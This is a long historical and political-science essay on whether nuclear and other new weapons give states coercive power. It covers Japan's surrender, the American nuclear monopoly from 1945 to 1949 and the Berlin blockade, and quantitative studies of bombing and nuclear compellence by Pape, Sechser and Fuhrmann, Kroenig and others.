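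The Strategic Bombing Survey found that many Japanese leaders became convinced of eventual defeat after losing the island of Saipan in July 1944, which put the homeland within range of American bombers. Japan surrendered 13 months later, just after the atomic bombings. The Survey blamed part of the delay on a political system that needed consensus among rival factions. Even a gain of ten months would be shorter than the time Japan's leaders took to surrender after many of them had come to expect defeat.

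### What the months were worth

A few more months of war would have made little difference to who won, but many more people would have died. Frank estimates that the war killed an average of 3,000 to 4,500 people a day in China alone, most of them civilians. At that rate, 79 more days would have meant roughly 240,000 to 360,000 more deaths there. Bernstein cites a much higher estimate of about 100,000 deaths a week across the whole war, or 1.1 million over eleven weeks. He puts deaths from the two atomic bombs at about 110,000 to 200,000.

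These figures are very uncertain. Frank's is an average over the whole war, and the rate in late 1945 could have been higher or lower. The result also depends heavily on when Japan would have surrendered without the bombs. If it would have surrendered three weeks later, Frank's rate gives about 60,000 to 95,000 additional deaths in China, fewer than the bombs caused. Deaths in China are only part of the total. A longer war would also have meant more firebombing and hunger in Japan, and more deaths among Allied prisoners, other Asian civilians and soldiers on every side.

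The extra time would also have affected which territory each side controlled. Hasegawa expects that by early September the Soviets would have held Manchuria, southern Sakhalin, all the Kuril Islands and possibly the whole of Korea. Their next target would have been Hokkaido. The United States might have resisted, or accepted a division of the island or some Soviet part in the occupation of Japan. Frank thinks that if the Soviet attack alone had ended the war, it would have been difficult or impossible to refuse Moscow a large occupation zone, probably including part of Tokyo.

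Judging by events on the mainland, many Japanese would have died under that occupation too. At least 2.2 million Japanese fell into Soviet hands in 1945, and Frank estimates that more than 300,000 died in Northeast Asia after the war, most of them civilians. As it was, Soviet troops kept advancing after the emperor's broadcast and were preparing to land on Hokkaido. According to Frank, Japanese resistance on Sakhalin and Truman's refusal to go beyond existing Allied agreements kept them out.

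## A natural test: the American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for 49 months, from the Trinity test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Japan was already close to defeat when the United States used the bomb, so its surrender is weak evidence of what the bomb could win from a strong opponent. The Soviet Union was such an opponent, with by far the largest army in Europe. If being the only country with a new weapon gives a state control over others, there should be some sign of it in those four years.

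The evidence is lopsided because failed threats are more likely than successful ones to leave a record. If fear of the bomb stopped Stalin from doing something, he had no reason to write that down. Historians can list what he did despite the monopoly but can only guess what else he would have done without it.

### How many bombs the United States had

Published figures for the American nuclear stockpile differ, and readers disagreed about them in the comments on Christiano's post about the abruptness of nuclear weapons. The official totals appear in the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. Norris (2013) dates their release to 1993 in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. A higher series appears in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, part of a standard collection of historical statistics,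 and in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, which the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP posted online.

| Year | Official total | Built that year | Combined force (megatons) | Higher series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 4.19 | 235 |

Each figure in the higher series for these years is the average of two neighboring official totals, rounded up where necessary, so the series is not independent evidence. The 110 for 1948, for instance, is halfway between 50 and 170. The official totals for 1947 and 1948 give the stock at the end of June, so whoever compiled the higher series probably wanted estimates for the end of each year.

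The American arsenal was tiny until 1948. The 13 bombs it held in 1947 had a combined force of 260,000 tons of TNT, about the tonnage that American bombers would have dropped on Japan in six months at the July 1945 rate. One commenter said the United States had barely a dozen bombs in 1948, but that was true a year earlier. Another said the arsenal was below 100 as late as 1948, which is right for most of that year.

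Even the official totals overstate how many bombs were ready to use. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Manhattan Project in January 1947. That spring it probably had parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. Kenneth Nichols, the army general who later ran the military side of the program, blamed a lack of urgency and a reluctance to stockpile a design that everyone knew was inefficient.

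### Aircraft, crews and assembly teams

Only specially modified B-29s could carry the bomb. The air force had 15 in August 1945. Strategic Air Command, the long-range bomber force set up in March 1946, had 23 after its first year and 35 about 15 months after that. It did not have more than 120 until January 1949. There were even fewer trained crews, with only six available at the start of 1948.

The modifications cost only $32,500 per aircraft. Secrecy was the main obstacle, because mechanics could wait six months for clearance to work on the planes. By March 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission had approved 124 clearances and had more than 3,200 applications waiting. Nobody had told the manufacturer of a new bomber, the B-45, how big the bomb was, and the finished plane couldn't carry it.

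The bombs also had to be assembled shortly before use. In early 1948 a team of 39 people took two days to prepare one. When tension over Berlin began to rise that March, the only trained team was in the Pacific for a series of tests. Planners estimated that the first bomb would take five days to reach the bombers in New Mexico, and doubted that 20 could be ready within a month. A new model cut assembly time to less than a day in late 1948.

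Distance added a political constraint. B-29s could not reach most Soviet targets from the United States, so an attack depended on bases in Britain, the Middle East or Okinawa. The British were willing to provide bases, but they wanted to know more about the war plans, and American law forbade sharing atomic secrets with them.

### What planners expected an attack to achieve

In early 1946 American planners proposed using 196 atomic bombs against 20 Soviet cities. The United States had nine at most, but the planners did not know this because hardly anyone knew the size of the stockpile.

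Later plans assumed a more realistic number of bombs but were no more optimistic about the war. They all assumed that the Soviets would attack first and overrun most of continental Europe while the Americans and British withdrew. Strategic Air Command would then bomb Soviet industry, and the war would continue for three years or more, eventually including a land invasion. Trojan, the plan in force in early 1949, called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 cities, the first 25 on the ninth day. Even by the higher count, the United States had only about 110 bombs at the start of that year.

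The Joint Chiefs of Staff asked a committee under an air force general, Hubert Harmon, what Trojan's atomic attack would accomplish. Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949), in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, assumed that every bomb would reach its target. On that generous assumption, they expected the following:

- **Industry.** The Soviet Union would lose 30 to 40 percent of its industrial capacity, though not permanently. Oil refining would suffer most.
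- **Casualties.** Up to 2.7 million people would die, and another 4 million would be injured.
- **Morale.** The bombing would not by itself "bring about capitulation". For most people it would confirm Soviet propaganda and increase their will to fight.
- **The army.** The Soviet ability to advance quickly into Western Europe and the Middle East "would not be seriously impaired", though shortages, above all of fuel, would weaken it later.

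The committee still called the bomb the only way to do serious damage quickly to the Soviet war economy, and wanted the United States to be ready to use it early. But it described a weapon that would help win a long war rather than end a war in days.

The forecast about morale was the least certain part. The Joint Chiefs called such conclusions "informed opinions" on a controversial matter. The air force chief, Hoyt Vandenberg, objected to the report, while the navy's chief, who was fighting the air force over budgets, was delighted with it. Still, the committee's pessimism fits what happened in Japan, where the bomb helped end the war partly because it gave leaders who already wanted peace a reason to surrender. If Soviet leaders had just conquered Western Europe, they would have been in a very different position, and their country had recently survived the loss of more than 20 million people.

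### Diplomacy under the monopoly

American leaders expected the bomb to help them in negotiations. Wellerstein quotes Churchill, who described Truman at Potsdam as "a changed man", newly firm with the Soviets after reading the full report of the Trinity test. Secretary of State Byrnes had similar hopes when he went to London in September 1945 for a meeting of foreign ministers. Stimson warned that drawing attention to the bomb during negotiations would only make the Soviets more suspicious.

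The Soviets decided not to look impressed. Molotov joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, refused to give way over Romania and Bulgaria, and let the meeting end without agreement. In December Byrnes traveled to Moscow and settled for much less than he had wanted. Stalin agreed to admit two opposition politicians to the Romanian government and to suggest that the Bulgarians do something similar. He also supported a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

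In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal to that commission. It would have put all dangerous atomic work under an international authority, which would own the mines and plants and inspect every country. No government could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs, but only in stages, after the controls were working. The Soviets replied that all countries should first ban the weapon and destroy existing stocks, and discuss controls afterwards.

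Each side asked the other to take the risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviets to open their country to inspectors and abandon their own program while the Americans still had bombs. The Soviet plan required the Americans to disarm without any way to check what the Soviets were building. In December 1946 the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet consent, and the monopoly gave the United States no means of compelling it.

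The monopoly achieved even less in Eastern Europe. By the spring of 1948, communist parties loyal to Moscow dominated Poland, Romania, Bulgaria, Hungary and Czechoslovakia. Soviet troops were already in most of these countries, and the United States had sent most of its own soldiers home.

Iran is a better candidate for a case where the American monopoly worked. Soviet troops stayed there past an agreed deadline in March 1946 and then left within about two months. Truman later said that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but nobody has found a record of one. Iran had promised the Soviets an oil concession, and its complaint at the United Nations had embarrassed them. The bomb may have influenced Stalin's decision to withdraw, but these other reasons are enough to explain it.

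### The Berlin blockade

The clearest challenge came in Berlin in June 1948, when the Soviets cut the roads, railways and canals to the western half of the city, which lay deep inside their occupation zone. They were trying to stop the Western powers from building a separate West German state. The American monopoly evidently did not deter them from starting a serious crisis.

Truman ruled out leaving Berlin or fighting his way into it. He approved an airlift, and in July 1948 he sent B-29s to England. None of them could carry the atomic bomb, and their crews believed they were on a training exercise. But newspapers assumed they were atomic bombers, and the retired air force chief Carl Spaatz encouraged the idea in a magazine article. The first bombers that could carry the bomb arrived in July 1949, two months after the blockade ended.

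The Joint Chiefs had doubted that an airlift could supply Berlin for long, but it delivered more than two million tons of cargo. The Soviets reopened the land routes in May 1949, and the creation of a West German state went ahead. This was a major Western victory, and it seems to have been due mostly to the cargo planes. The B-29s may have discouraged the Soviets from shooting at the airlift. But Stalin kept the blockade going for ten months after the bombers arrived, so even if he believed the threat, it did not make him give in.

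### The Soviet program and the wrong forecasts

The monopoly did produce one rapid change in Soviet policy. Stalin responded to the American weapon by expanding the Soviet bomb project rather than making concessions. Soviet physicists had been working on a bomb since 1943, but on a small scale. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put the secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a special committee with almost unlimited access to labor and materials.

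Beria's scientists had two large advantages over those of the Manhattan Project. They knew that a bomb was possible, and they had a description of one. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory, had given Soviet agents the design of the plutonium bomb, and the scientists copied it closely because they could be confident that it would work. Uranium was scarce, but new mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia helped to supply it. The first Soviet reactor started in December 1946 and the first large plutonium reactor in June 1948, 14 months before the test.

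In April 1945 Stimson told Truman, in a memorandum Wellerstein reproduces, that the United States almost certainly could not remain the only owner of the bomb "indefinitely". Officials disagreed about how long the monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's senior scientific advisers, had estimated in 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. Groves, who thought the Soviets lacked good uranium ore and industrial skill, gave estimates of up to 20 years.

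Intelligence analysts came to favor a date in between. In 1948 they judged that the Soviets might have a bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably by mid-1953. The Central Intelligence Agency repeated those dates in a memorandum of 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test. Anyone who relied on the most probable date when the Berlin blockade began would have expected the monopoly to last about five more years, but it lasted only 14 more months.

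Molotov had already announced in November 1947 that the secret of the bomb had long ceased to exist. Western officials largely dismissed this as a bluff, but the bomb's design was no longer a secret.

### The case for preventive war

A few Americans wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. The best known was John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the bomb and helped found game theory. He was confident that Soviet spies had obtained much of the design, and he expected a Soviet arsenal to lead to war, so he thought it would be better to fight while only one side had the bomb. He is supposed to have said that war with the Russians was "not a question of whether but of when", and that if others proposed bombing them tomorrow, he would ask why not today. These remarks first appeared in a 1957 magazine obituary, so their wording is uncertain.

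The argument for preventive war depends on how likely a later nuclear war was and how likely an attack was to prevent it. Suppose, for illustration, that a preventive war would kill 10 million people and a later nuclear war 100 million. If attacking were certain to prevent the later war, it would save lives on average whenever the chance of that war was above 10 percent. If attacking had only an even chance of preventing it, the threshold would rise to 20 percent. Von Neumann thought a later war was close to certain. No such war happened, but that doesn't settle how high the risk was in 1948. One commenter on Christiano's post noted that von Neumann looks right if the world was very lucky to survive the Cold War, and badly wrong if mutual deterrence was bound to keep the peace.

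The calculation also leaves out many officials' main objection, that killing millions of people to prevent a war that might never happen would be monstrous. When a few military men and one member of the administration openly suggested preventive war in 1950, Truman told the country on the radio that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. In 1947 a board of experts studying the atomic tests at Bikini had made the milder proposal that the government redefine aggression so that it could strike first when an attack was imminent. Parts of the board's report are said to have disturbed Truman too.

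Domestic politics also weighed against a surprise attack. Voters wanted soldiers home and taxes lower, and by December 1946 only two of the air force's 218 groups remained combat-ready. A surprise attack would have required a democratic government to prepare in secret for a war its public did not want, and to keep allies who had not agreed to it.

It was also unclear whether an attack would succeed. American intelligence knew very little about where Soviet factories were, and even less about the atomic program's secret sites. NSC-68, a policy paper written for Truman in April 1950, rejected preventive war partly on moral grounds and partly because atomic attacks alone would probably not make the Soviet government surrender. Soviet armies could still take most of Europe and Asia.

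Those armies gave Stalin a substitute for nuclear retaliation. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the cornerstone of nuclear deterrence is a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked with them. The Soviets had no such ability before 1949, but they could answer an attack on Moscow by marching to the English Channel, and the Americans had no quick way to protect Western Europe.

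### Truman and control of the bomb

Even a stronger arsenal might have gone unused, because Truman did not want to use it. Wellerstein argues that Truman was possibly the most anti-nuclear American president of the twentieth century, although he publicly defended the bombing of Japan. Wellerstein also argues that Truman did not understand before the bombing of Hiroshima that the target was a city full of civilians. At Potsdam, Truman wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one".

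His behavior afterwards supports this reading. According to a cabinet member's diary, Truman said on 10 August 1945 that he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. In drafts of a speech that December, he called the bomb a means of "wholesale slaughter of human beings". He could have said these things out of guilt without changing policy, so what he did with the weapons is stronger evidence.

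The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put civilians in charge of the bombs, and Truman kept it that way. During the Berlin crisis the military asked for custody, arguing that divided control would cause delays in an emergency. Truman refused, telling his advisers that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop a bomb, and that it was not a military weapon because it killed women and children. Two months earlier he had asked for a war plan without atomic bombs, in case the world agreed to outlaw them.

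Truman did not rule out using the atomic bomb again. In September 1948 he told his defense secretary, James Forrestal, that he prayed he would never have to make such a decision again, but would if necessary. He also approved the increase in production that took the arsenal from 13 bombs to 170 in two years. Wellerstein attributes the gap between Truman's hopes and his policies to the domestic and international politics of the time. Truman ended up keeping the arsenal as a last resort and hardly used it for bargaining.

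### Was a four-year lead decisive?

Christiano suggested that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would be a decisive strategic advantage, and that a two-year lead probably would not. He asked people who knew the history better to correct him. In the discussion that followed, he added that the United States probably did have such an advantage, and could have stopped the Soviets from developing nuclear weapons, but "didn't push it". That ability falls well short of the complete world domination in Bostrom's definition, although a state that could stop every rival from arming might eventually achieve it.

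Several commenters replied that the weapons could not have given the United States a decisive advantage. They argued that there were too few bombs, Soviet jets could have shot down the slow bombers, and the Soviet army could have taken Western Europe in response. One thought a decisive advantage would have required a lead of about ten years.

They were right about numbers but probably too pessimistic about the bombers. In British tests, a jet fighter had time for only one pass at a high-flying B-29 in good weather and could not intercept it in bad weather. An official evaluation in January 1950 estimated that 70 to 85 percent of the attacking aircraft would reach their targets, though as many as half might be lost over the whole operation. The evaluation acknowledged having little information about Soviet defenses. More seriously, Harmon and colleagues did not expect surrender even though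 they had assumed perfect delivery.

A defender of Christiano's view answered that the arsenal was small only because the United States had chosen not to exploit its lead, and that if it had kept up war production in 1945, it would have had far more bombs, along with the air bases and escorts to deliver them. Groves's July 1945 forecast that output would reach seven bombs a month by December gives this some support. If output had then stayed at that rate, the United States would have had more than 100 bombs by the end of 1946, when it actually had about a dozen, and the 133 that Trojan required by about May 1947. The forecast may have been too optimistic, since engineers shut down one of the three plutonium reactors in 1946 to preserve it. But even half that rate would have produced several times the actual arsenal.

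So the monopoly's weakness had different causes at different times, and they are worth separating:

- **The lead was too small.** Until early 1948 the United States could have damaged several Soviet cities but could not have carried out any of its own war plans. By 1949 it could have done enormous damage, though probably not enough to force a surrender or save Western Europe.
- **People did not recognize its size or length.** Groves told a fellow general who asked about the stockpile in 1947 that he forced himself to forget the numbers. Two years later Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the Atomic Energy Act, complained that only a few people knew whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). Officials who expected the monopoly to last into the 1950s also had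 less reason to hurry.
- **Its owner would not use it.** Truman refused to threaten or start an atomic war for anything less than national survival or the defense of Europe, and most of his officials agreed with him.

These causes reinforced one another. Truman hated the bomb, so he had little reason to demand more of them in 1946, and the belief that there was plenty of time made it look safe not to. The United States may therefore have had an opportunity to build a decisive advantage, but the arsenal it actually had was not one. Building that advantage would have meant staying mobilized after the most destructive war in history to threaten a recent ally, without knowing that the opportunity would last only four years. It might still have failed, because more bombs would not have helped the Americans find the Soviet reactors.

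The United States kept its lead in nuclear weapons after its monopoly ended. CNDP lists one Soviet bomb in 1949, five in 1950 and 120 in 1953. One commenter quoted a far higher figure of 300 to 400 for 1953. The official American totals were 299 in 1950 and 1,169 in 1953. The United States could do much more damage to the Soviet Union in the years after it lost its monopoly than during most of the monopoly itself.

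## Comparisons across cases: coercion and the adoption of new weapons

Japan surrendered to the United States, which had just used its only two finished atomic bombs. Over the next four years, the Soviet Union conceded very little to the United States, even as the American stockpile grew. Two cases can't show which outcome is more typical, so political scientists have looked for patterns in larger samples. Some who study coercion examine when governments give in to threats or force, while others who study adoption examine how quickly armies and economies learn to use new technology.

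### Thirty-three bombing campaigns

In *Bombing to Win*, Pape (1996) examined 33 campaigns in which one state used or threatened strategic bombing to coerce an opponent, from the German raids on Britain in 1917 to the Gulf War of 1991. He left out cases with trivial demands, such as Britain's bombing of tribesmen in Aden in 1934, partly to collect a $500 fine. He also left out threats so vague that the target might not have noticed them.

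A campaign counts as a success if the target met the demands while it could still put up organized military resistance. If the attacker had to defeat the target completely first, coercion failed, even though the attacker won the war. By this test, coercion failed against Germany in 1945 and succeeded against Japan. A success counts even if the attacker did not expect it. Italy's surrender in 1943 counts, although the Allies then held only a sliver of the Italian mainland.

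Pape scored each target on two scales. *Civilian vulnerability* is "high" when at least 1 percent of the population might die despite the best precautions, and "very high" at 5 percent. *Military vulnerability* depends on whether leaders expected to take or hold the territory in dispute. It is "medium" if extra effort could still reduce the danger, "high" if even extra effort could not guarantee success, and "very high" if they were almost certain to lose. When a score changed during a campaign, he split it into separate cases, which gave him 40 in all. The table shows how many succeeded.

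| | Military vulnerability high or very high | Military vulnerability medium or low | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Civilian vulnerability high or very high** | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| **Civilian vulnerability medium or low** | 8 of 9 | 0 of 15 | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| **All cases** | 14 of 17 (82%) | 2 of 23 (9%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Military vulnerability made an enormous difference to whether coercion succeeded, and civilian vulnerability made a small one. The small difference comes from four cases that Pape classes as nuclear: Japan in August 1945, China in the Korean War in 1953, Britain and France in the Suez crisis of 1956, and the Soviet Union in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Coercion succeeded in all four. Without them, the success rate is one in three whether civilian vulnerability was high or low.

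### Why denial works better than punishment

Pape explains the pattern with a simple equation for the value a government places on continuing to resist:

R = B × p(B) − C × p(C)

B is the benefit of holding out and p(B) is the chance of getting it. C is the harm from holding out and p(C) is the chance of suffering it. The government gives in when R falls below zero.

Suppose a province is worth 100 to a government, which thinks it has a 60 percent chance of keeping it by fighting and will suffer losses worth 40 either way. Fighting has an expected value of 20 (60 percent of 100, minus 40), so the government fights. If bombing its cities raises the losses to 55, the expected value falls to 5 and it still fights. If the losses stay at 40 but enough of its army is destroyed to cut its chance of success to 30 percent, the expected value falls to minus 10 and it concedes.

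Punishment raises C, the cost of continued resistance, while denial lowers p(B), the probability that resistance will achieve its aims. Pape thinks conventional bombs rarely do more damage than a modern state will endure for territory it cares about. Bombing usually doesn't bring down governments either, because frightened people concentrate on their own survival and the police and army remain loyal. The Russian revolution of 1917 and the German revolution of 1918 followed disasters at the front, when soldiers stopped obeying orders.

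Two American bombing campaigns against North Vietnam show how much the results of bombing depend on the opponent. Bombing from 1965 to 1968 failed, while a campaign against similar targets in 1972 helped produce a cease-fire. According to Pape, the North had switched from guerrilla war, which needs few supplies, to a conventional offensive that needed a constant flow of fuel and ammunition. Bombing supply lines could wreck the offensive but not the guerrilla war. Even in 1972, the United States could not make the North withdraw from the territory it held in South Vietnam.

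Pape also considered a large gain in capability, guided bombs that could hit a single room. He found that they made aircraft much more dangerous to armies in the field but added nothing to the coercive power of attacks on cities, industry or leaders. In 1991 American planners hoped to paralyze Iraq by striking its leadership and communications, but that part of the campaign failed. Better accuracy did not help much because poor accuracy had not been the main obstacle. National leaders mostly send short, general orders, which couriers can carry, and commanders in the field can often act without them.

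### Why governments give in late

Pape gives several reasons why even successful coercion usually takes longer than the equation suggests. A government that has demanded sacrifices may fall if it admits they were pointless. Officers may expect the victor to abolish their army. Governments at war also suppress criticism and keep military information secret, so bad news reaches few people, who are reluctant to believe it.

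Leaders hold out longest when they expect surrender to destroy them as a class. The Nazis had no standing in German society apart from their control of the state, whereas Japan's ruling families had staffed every modern government and could hope to survive defeat. That helps explain why Japan surrendered while it still had about two million soldiers in the home islands, but Germany fought until the Allies had overrun it.

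Pape writes that coercive successes with only a small fraction of the losses and expense of fighting are "virtually unknown". His own list includes at least one, from 1938, when Germany got Britain and France to press Czechoslovakia into giving up the Sudetenland, its fortified border region, without a war. He thinks coercion saved the United States at most a final round of fighting against Japan, China, North Vietnam and Iraq. If he is right, a state that gained a powerful new conventional weapon would usually still have to come close to winning with it before a determined enemy gave way.

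He makes an exception for nuclear weapons, which can threaten more harm than any state could bear. He thinks a state that could destroy an opponent without limit, and without facing retaliation, would almost certainly get its way unless moral or political limits held it back.

### Japan as a test of denial

Japan appears twice among the 40 cases. Until August 1945 Pape rates its civilian vulnerability as high and its military vulnerability as medium, and coercion fails. In August both become very high, and coercion succeeds. The scores alone therefore can't show which change mattered.

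To separate them, Pape traces when civilian leaders, the emperor and the army each became more willing to surrender. He counts seven shifts and connects at most two with danger to civilians, both after Hiroshima. He links none to the fire raids that began in March. The emperor began pressing for peace in June, after Admiral Kiyoshi Hasegawa reported that factories were short of raw materials and often produced defective weapons. The army first accepted a limited settlement after losing the island of Okinawa that month, and stopped blocking surrender only after the Soviet attack.

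Pape concludes that the blockade, the threat of invasion and the Soviet attack would have brought surrender at about the same time in August without the firebombing or the atomic bombs. This is too confident, for several reasons:

- **The news from Manchuria.** He argues that the rapid defeat of Japan's army there convinced the generals that they could not defend the homeland. But on 9 August Tokyo had only early reports that badly undercounted the invaders, and General Umezu told the emperor that the defense plan still held.
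- **The classification of the bomb.** He treats atomic bombing as a danger to civilians. If Suzuki and Frank are right that it also ruined Ketsu-Go, denial could have been decisive partly because of the bomb.
- **The death toll.** He argues that the atomic bombs added little because conventional raids had already done so much harm, and gives a total of 900,000 civilian deaths from bombing. That is 1.2 percent of the population. The lower figure of about 330,000 would be less than half of 1 percent.

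His history and his statistics are also in some tension, because he counts August 1945 as one of his four successes for nuclear coercion while arguing that the bomb wasn't needed. He first developed the theory by studying Japan and Vietnam, so its fit with Japan is not independent evidence for it.

### Criticism of the denial theory

Pape's theory gets 37 of the 40 outcomes right. He compares this with tossing a coin. A fairer comparison is with always predicting that coercion will fail, which would get 24 right, and the theory still does much better than that. But leaders' confidence is hard to score, and a researcher who knows which governments gave in may be more inclined to judge that those governments had lost hope.

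The three errors were all cases where the theory predicted that the target would give in and it didn't: the Spanish Republic in early 1939, Britain and France over Poland later that year, and Germany in 1945. All 12 non-nuclear successes involved high or very high military vulnerability. This suggests that, without nuclear weapons, a hopeless military position is nearly always necessary for coercion to succeed, but not always enough.

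In a later statistical study, *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (2001), Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter extended the record to 1999 and examined several factors together. Their results support the main finding that military vulnerability made success more likely and civilian vulnerability had no clear effect.

Other critics accept that denial matters but doubt that it is the whole explanation. Sullivan (1995), in *The Mechanism for Strategic Coercion*, a US Air Force thesis, compares Pape's denial theory with one by Joseph Engelbrecht. Pape treats a government as a single rational decision-maker weighing gains and losses. Engelbrecht starts from competing factions and argues that leaders surrender when the war begins to threaten something they value more than what they were fighting for. Sullivan concludes that coercion probably needs both denial and such a threat.

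The Japanese records fit this combination fairly well, since by August continuing the war seemed to endanger the imperial house more than surrender did.

*Targeting National Security* (Shrader 1997), another Air Force thesis, argues that coercion works when an attacker erodes a state's security faster than the state can rebuild it. Shrader thinks this explains limited operations, such as the American raid on Libya in 1986, better than a theory about control of territory does. But almost any concession could be explained afterwards as a response to lost security, so the idea is harder to disprove than Pape's.

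### Threats by states with and without nuclear weapons

Four cases are too few to settle what nuclear weapons can do, and Pape's rules exclude some of the most relevant history. He doesn't count Truman's dispatch of B-29s to Britain during the Berlin crisis, because he found no evidence that the Soviets understood it as a threat to attack. He acknowledges that leaving out ambiguous threats may make threats against civilians look more effective than they are.

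Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, used a much larger sample to study *compellent* threats, which demand that another state change what it is doing, rather than *deterrent* threats, which only warn it not to start something. Researchers had largely neglected compellent threats. Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats* reports that a search of security studies articles published between 1960 and 2006 found 152 with "deterrence" or "deterrent" in the title and only four with "compellence" or "compellent". The two standard datasets on international disputes did not separate the two kinds of threat, so Sechser built a new dataset.

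The collection covers about 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001, according to a commentary by CNAS (2014). It counts a threat as successful if the target met all the demands without the challenger having to use large-scale force. This test is stricter than Pape's, and a surrender after two atomic attacks would not count as a success.

Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of the book that Sechser and Fuhrmann later wrote on the subject, gives the main results for 210 threats:

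| Who made the threat | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| States with nuclear weapons | 20% |
| States without nuclear weapons (the comparison for all nuclear states) | 32% |
| Nuclear states threatening a target that had none | 16% |
| States without nuclear weapons (the comparison for these one-sided cases) | 33% |

Nuclear states succeeded only ten times, which implies that they made about 50 of the threats. Six more successes would have raised their rate to 32 percent. With so few successes, these rates do not show that having the bomb makes threats fail, but they are evidence against the belief that a nuclear monopoly brings a large and dependable advantage. The Arms Control Association reports that the two researchers also tested for partial success, in which the target met only some of the demands.

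Sechser and Fuhrmann call nuclear weapons "uniquely poor instruments of compellence". They argue that a threat works best when the challenger could seize what it wants and would suffer little from carrying out the threat. A nuclear weapon can't capture a province, and using one over a minor dispute would do the challenger enormous political harm. The target therefore has reason to doubt the threat, however destructive the weapon is.

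### The opposing studies

Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), published in the same issue of the same journal, reached a very different result. It examined crises between nuclear-armed states, using 52 observations, and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to prevail. On the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Kroenig called the relationship "strong and unambiguous" and said it held up in many variations of the test. He also defended the crisis data as well established.

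In *Winning with the Bomb* (2009), Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal found that nuclear states facing opponents without nuclear weapons were more likely to prevail, and that their crises tended to be shorter. This conflicts more directly with the 16 percent success rate, because that rate also concerns nuclear states facing non-nuclear opponents.

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Kroenig, Beardsley and Asal asked which side prevailed in a crisis, which a state can do by keeping what it already has. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted only demands for change. Nuclear weapons could therefore help states prevail in crises by protecting what they have, without helping them much to extract concessions. Pape gives a general reason to expect this, since governments will usually accept greater losses to keep something than others will accept to take it.

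It isn't always easy to decide which state wanted the change. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, on Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, Beardsley questions whether some findings depend on which state the researchers label the challenger, citing the Cuban missile crisis. The United States demanded that the Soviets remove their missiles, but the Soviets had changed the situation by putting them in Cuba. The data include only ten nuclear successes, so a few such judgments could make a real difference.

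### Threats that leave no record

A more basic difficulty is selection. Researchers can count only the disputes and threats that occurred, and states decide whether to start a dispute or make a threat partly by considering who is stronger. A very effective weapon might produce few recorded successes because opponents avoid provoking its owner.

Suppose a nuclear state has 100 disagreements with weaker neighbors. In 60 of them, the neighbor gives way before anyone makes a threat. The other 40 involve unusually stubborn governments or unusually important issues. The nuclear state makes threats in all 40 and succeeds in eight. A researcher who counts only threats would record a success rate of 20 percent, although the stronger state got its way in 68 of the 100 disagreements.

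Strong states may also demand more. Another post on Duck of Minerva imagines a strong state that demands 90 percent of whatever is in dispute and a weak one that demands 30 percent. If each succeeds half the time, the strong state gains 45 percent on average and the weak one 15 percent, a threefold difference in bargaining power that comparing their success rates does not show.

This matters particularly for nuclear weapons because their owners seldom mention them. *Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's 2017 book, describes the common belief among scholars that nuclear states have an advantage even when they make no nuclear threat. Sechser and Fuhrmann compared all threats by nuclear states with those by other states, which can capture some of this unspoken influence but misses cases where a state got what it wanted without making a demand.

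Beardsley also points out in H-Diplo/ISSF's roundtable that ambitious states and those in dangerous places are more likely to build nuclear weapons. Such states may face harder opponents or make bolder demands even without the weapons. Their record would then reflect their situation as well as their weapons.

These objections don't prove that nuclear weapons have great coercive power. A weapon with much hidden influence could leave the same public record as a weapon with none, so researchers can't distinguish the two from the statistics alone. Cases in which the opponent couldn't take the weapon into account beforehand would be more informative.

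### When the weapon comes as a surprise

Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, divide cases of nuclear threats into two groups. In the first, both sides know about the weapons and can avoid a confrontation. The states that go ahead anyway tend to be well matched in strength and determination, so nobody can predict the winner from the size of the arsenals. In the second, the threat surprises a target that is already committed.

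*Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024), a draft of the study, explains why surprise should matter. If neither side considered nuclear weapons when the crisis or war began, a large advantage in them should improve the owner's chances. Downes and Glaser found that nuclear compellence succeeded 30 percent of the time overall, and that the successes generally fitted this explanation.

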